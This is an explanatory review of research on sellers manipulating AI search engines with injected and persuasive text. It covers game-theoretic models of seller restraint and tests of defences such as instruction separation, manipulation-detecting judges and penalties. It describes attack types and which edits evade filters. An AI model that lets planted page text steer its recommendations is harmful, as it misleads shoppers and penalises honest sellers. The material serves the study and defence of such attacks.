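Nestaas and colleagues asked AI search engines to recommend one of four invented products, using cameras on Bing Copilot and books on Perplexity. They put attack text on none, some or all of the product pages. When only some sellers attacked, the search engines recommended the attackers more often than the rest. When all four attacked, each did worse than when none attacked.

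The size of the loss depended on the model. On Perplexity, Claude 3 Opus often refused to recommend anything after reading several attacks. When a model on Perplexity did recommend a single book, that book almost always included attack text.

The paper's appendix reports the same pattern for invented products competing with real ones, but this evidence is weaker. The book test with three attackers included seven books instead of four, and the extra books alone could lower each book's rate. For cameras, the text gives lower rates with one attacker than with three, which contradicts its own conclusion, probably because of a swapped chart reference.

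In another test, up to three single-source news tools attacked one another. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the attackers but selected them less often overall as more tools attacked. Claude 3 Opus switched from its usual neutral tool to the attacker when only one tool attacked, but when several did, it went back to the neutral tool or called none.

### Is this a prisoner's dilemma?

A strict prisoner's dilemma has two conditions: attacking must pay whatever the others do, and all must lose when everyone attacks.

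Nestaas and colleagues support the first condition by comparing attackers with honest sellers in the same search. But a seller deciding whether to attack needs to compare its own results with and without attacking. If three sellers are already attacking, the last honest one must compare how often it is recommended now with how often it would be recommended as one of four attackers. Joining could lower that rate, especially with a model that stops recommending anything. The paper's charts include numbers that may be meant as this comparison, but Nestaas and colleagues do not explain them.

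Before any attack, Copilot recommended both of two comparable cameras every time, so the first seller to attack could only lower the rival's recommendation rate. If the payoff is a seller's own rate, the first attacker gains nothing and the first condition fails.

The answer changes if we measure market share. Suppose the two cameras are the only ones for sale, and shoppers choose evenly among those Copilot recommends. Each seller starts with half the customers. If Copilot still recommends the attacker's camera every time but the rival's only 40% of the time, the attacker's share rises to 80%. The first condition now holds, but the second fails, because when all sellers attack and the model treats them alike, their shares are the same as before.

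If the payoff is sales, sellers could face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by attacking but all are worse off when everyone attacks. Widespread attacks may shrink the whole market, because the model recommends nothing or shoppers stop trusting it. The 2024 tests did not measure sales, so this is plausible but unproven. Claude 3 Opus's choice of news tools does not fit a prisoner's dilemma, because the single-source tools received almost no calls before the attacks and were hardly worse off when they all attacked.

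Ordinary rewriting also loses its value when competitors copy it. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) measured how far products moved up in GPT-4o-mini's answer when between one and ten competitors improved their descriptions with the same method. The best method, a summary written for the model and placed at the top of the page, moved a retail product up 0.36 places when only one seller used it. The average gain fell towards zero as more sellers adopted it.

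Much of that fall follows from how rankings work, since one product can rise only if another drops. The measure therefore cannot show whether all sellers lose sales together. Most methods did little even when only one seller used them, and only three of 54 combinations of method and subject area gave a statistically clear gain. By comparison, moving a retail product to the best position in the model's context raised it 2.77 places in the ranking.

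### Could sellers agree to hold back?

Sellers meet the same rivals repeatedly, so fear of retaliation might restrain them. Hu (2025), in *Dynamics of Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Model-Based Search Engines*, models this with two identical sellers who choose in every period whether to attack. An attack costs c and succeeds with probability p. The market is worth 1, and a seller whose attack alone succeeds takes all of it. If both attacks succeed, the sellers split a market whose value has fallen to β. The average payoffs for one period are:

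- Neither seller attacks: R = 1/2.
- Only this seller attacks: T = 1/2 + p/2 − c.
- Only the rival attacks: S = 1/2 − p/2.
- Both attack: Q = 1/2 − (1 − β)p²/2 − c.

These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > Q > S, which requires attacks to be cheap enough. Hu first assumes that after one attack, both sellers attack forever. The discount factor δ says how much a seller values the next period's profit relative to this period's. Restraint is worth R/(1 − δ) in total, while attacking is worth T + δQ/(1 − δ). Restraint therefore pays if

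δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − Q) = (p − 2c)/(p + (1 − β)p²).

The table applies Hu's formulas to an attack that costs 5% of the market's value (c = 0.05) and leaves 40% of that value when both attacks succeed (β = 0.4). The last column gives the threshold under a milder rule, in which the rival retaliates once and then stops. This threshold is 1 − 2c/p.

| Chance of success (p) | Payoff from attacking alone (T) | Payoff when both attack (Q) | Lowest δ for restraint, permanent retaliation | Lowest δ for restraint, single retaliation |
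|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.900 | 0.207 | 0.577 | 0.889 |
| 50% | 0.700 | 0.375 | 0.615 | 0.800 |
| 25% | 0.575 | 0.431 | 0.522 | 0.600 |

Under permanent retaliation, a partial defence can backfire. Sellers with a discount factor of 0.6 hold back when attacks succeed 90% of the time, but attack when a defence cuts this to 50%. The defence reduces the gain from attacking, but it reduces the damage from a lasting conflict even more. A stronger defence that cuts the success rate to 25% makes them hold back again. Under single retaliation, every reduction in the success rate makes restraint easier, so whether a partial defence can backfire depends on how sellers retaliate.

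Whether sellers hold back also depends on c, the cost of an attack. Hu estimates that c could be anywhere from 0.00015 to 0.45, depending on what the search traffic is worth. A line of hidden text costs very little to write. With c close to zero and permanent retaliation, the thresholds are 0.649, 0.769 and 0.870, so restraint becomes harder as attacks weaken. The temptation also shrinks, because a weaker attack wins fewer customers.

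Hu also considers sellers who choose the strength of their attack. In the example with c = 0.05 and δ = 0.6, the most profitable success rate is about 56%, because stronger attacks do too much damage once both sellers attack, so a defence that caps success at 70% would have no effect. This result assumes that both sellers use the same strength in every period.

Hu's model may overstate how easily sellers can restrain one another, because it assumes each seller sees at the end of every period whether the other attacked. Real attackers can hide text or put it on someone else's page, so a seller who loses recommendations may not know whether a rival attacked or the AI search model changed. Hu acknowledges this and argues that noisier information would make restraint harder.

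The assumption that sellers are equal matters even more. Suppose one seller's attacks succeed 90% of the time and the other's 25%, with the same costs as before. Under Hu's payoffs, the stronger seller then earns 0.708 per period when both attack, compared with 0.5 when neither does. Retaliation cannot deter a seller who earns more when both attack, so any restraint would have to come from outside.

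### Separating instructions from data

Some defences aim to make the model obey only the user and the operator. Developers can mark the user's instructions with special tokens, or train the model to distinguish instructions from retrieved text or to give priority to instructions from some sources. Nestaas and colleagues describe these methods as only partly effective, and could not test them on closed commercial systems. Even a perfect version would not stop text that persuades the model without giving it instructions.

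Another proposal is to split the retrieved pages among several models and combine their answers. This suits factual questions, where most pages should agree. Nestaas and colleagues doubt that it would work for recommendations, where the model has to choose among competing products.

### Detecting manipulated text

Filters can target persuasion because they assess the text itself. *GEO-BENCH* (Nimase, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared 15 ways of editing a description to raise its rank, using 729 products and documents as targets. It measured rank gain on a scale where 1 means moving from last place to first, so a gain of 0.18 in a list of ten is about 1.6 places.

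They then asked a language model to judge whether each description was written to influence a ranking system instead of to inform a buyer. They set this judge to flag 6% of unedited descriptions. A second filter checked for promotional words such as "best". The table shows how much gain remained when Llama 3.1 8B ranked the items after the filters had removed the edits they flagged.

| Type of edit | Gain without a filter | Edits the judge flagged | Gain left after the judge | Gain left after both filters |
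|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garbled text optimized on the model's weights (StealthRank) | 0.031 | 100% | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Text from repeated trials, written by Llama 3.1 8B | 0.179 | 60% | 0.074 | 0.054 |
| Text from repeated trials, written by Qwen2.5 14B | 0.177 | 22% | 0.136 | 0.081 |
| Several style improvements combined | 0.125 | 31% | 0.108 | 0.015 |
| Added quotations | 0.105 | 76% | 0.020 | 0.007 |
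| More authoritative tone | 0.083 | 10% | 0.078 | 0.043 |

The repeated trials used a language model to propose sentences and kept those that raised the item's rank. Several fluent edits kept most of their gain when the judge was used alone, and the keyword filter caught different edits. Using both removed more of the gain but also flagged 10% of unedited descriptions. Filters for unnatural wording would not help much, since the fluent edits were more predictable than the original text.

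These results may overstate how well the judge detects attacks. Nimase and colleagues did not let attackers adapt to the judge, though a seller who kept losing rank probably would. The judge also looked for an intention to influence the ranking, which does not show whether a claim is true.

*SCI-Defense* (Yu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) looks for specific methods of persuasion instead. Its judge scores pages for appeals to authority, claims of popularity, false urgency, attacks on competitors, and stories that lead the reader to a verdict. One high score is usually enough to flag a page. The system moves flagged pages to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason so sellers can appeal.

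The system was tested on 1,152 attacks that a program had refined against the ranking model. It caught 89.6% of the attacks that imitated step-by-step reasoning and 96.2% of those that imitated customer reviews, and it wrongly flagged 1.2% of honest texts. It blocked 449 of the 467 attacks that had lifted their target into the top three.

The system was worse at detecting persuasion on informational web pages, where it caught 50% of the reasoning attacks and 77% of the review attacks, compared with 98% and 100% on Amazon listings. The original attacks were also long, and a simple length check did almost as well as the system overall. When Yu and colleagues shortened the attacks to the length of honest descriptions, 17.5% to 19% still reached the top three, and the system reduced this only to between 15% and 19%.

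The system also missed most subtler edits, flagging only 2.1% of rewrites in an authoritative tone, 2.7% of those with added statistics and 1.9% of those stuffed with keywords. These edits hardly changed the rankings in this study, but an authoritative tone raised ranks in the tests by Nimase and colleagues. The harm from missing them therefore depends on which model does the ranking.

GPT-4o-mini wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the text, which may have made the attacks easier to recognize. TopCited.ai, a company listed among the paper's affiliations, already uses the system. At the same error rate of about 1.2%, a shop with a million honest listings would wrongly demote about 12,000 of them.

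Moving a flagged page down the rankings may also leave some of the damage in place, because the ranking model has already read the page and any attack in it could have lowered a rival's position. Removing flagged pages before the model reads them would prevent this.

### Showing where a recommendation came from

Search engines could also show the user which text led to a recommendation. This can expose persuasive text that contains no instructions to the model, such as a doubtful claim on a seller's page that led the model to choose the product. An ordinary list of citations is not enough, because it can omit the page behind an external attack.

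Nestaas and colleagues point out that researchers still have no reliable way to trace an answer to its sources. Even if they had one, many users would not check the explanation it gave, and attackers could use that explanation to learn which claims influence the model's answers.

### Penalties and rewards

Bing and Google already forbid attempts to manipulate AI answers, and Bing threatens to demote or remove offending sites. In Hu's model, an expected penalty works like a higher attack cost, which makes restraint easier to sustain under either form of retaliation. If two equal sellers have a discount factor of 0.5 and their attacks succeed 90% of the time, the cost of attacking must rise from 0.05 to about 0.104 to stop them. A fine equal to one period's normal profit would raise the cost enough if the search engine imposed it on about 11% of attacks.

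That calculation assumes the search engine punishes the right seller, but external attacks make this hard to do. The rules can cover persuasive text that contains no instructions to the model, but the search engine would still have to check which claims are true.

Penalties can also hurt sellers whose pages deserve to be found. In *Mechanism Design for Generative Engine*, Xu, Guo and Xiong (2026) simulated five rounds in which a seller rewrote pages to gain citations and a platform adapted its defence. When Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite answered shopping questions, removing suspicious pages cut the rewritten pages' visibility by 50.2%, leaving them 50.8% less visible than before the rewriting. Warning the model about suspicious pages had little effect.

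Xu and colleagues instead combined a penalty for suspicious rewriting with a reward for making checkable facts easier to find. This cut the rewritten pages' visibility by 14.4% and left it 2.2% above its original level. A language model rated the resulting pages slightly more factual, at 0.820 out of 1, compared with 0.778 to 0.788 under the other defences. Without the penalty, sellers collected the reward while continuing to manipulate the answers.

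The reward can discourage persuasion that contains no instructions, because unsupported boasts receive no reward. To decide which facts count, the system compares each page with its earlier version. When Xu and colleagues let the system rely on a supporting page that the attacker had written, it missed many invented claims. But the earlier version also comes from the seller, so a false claim that was there from the start would still count as supported.
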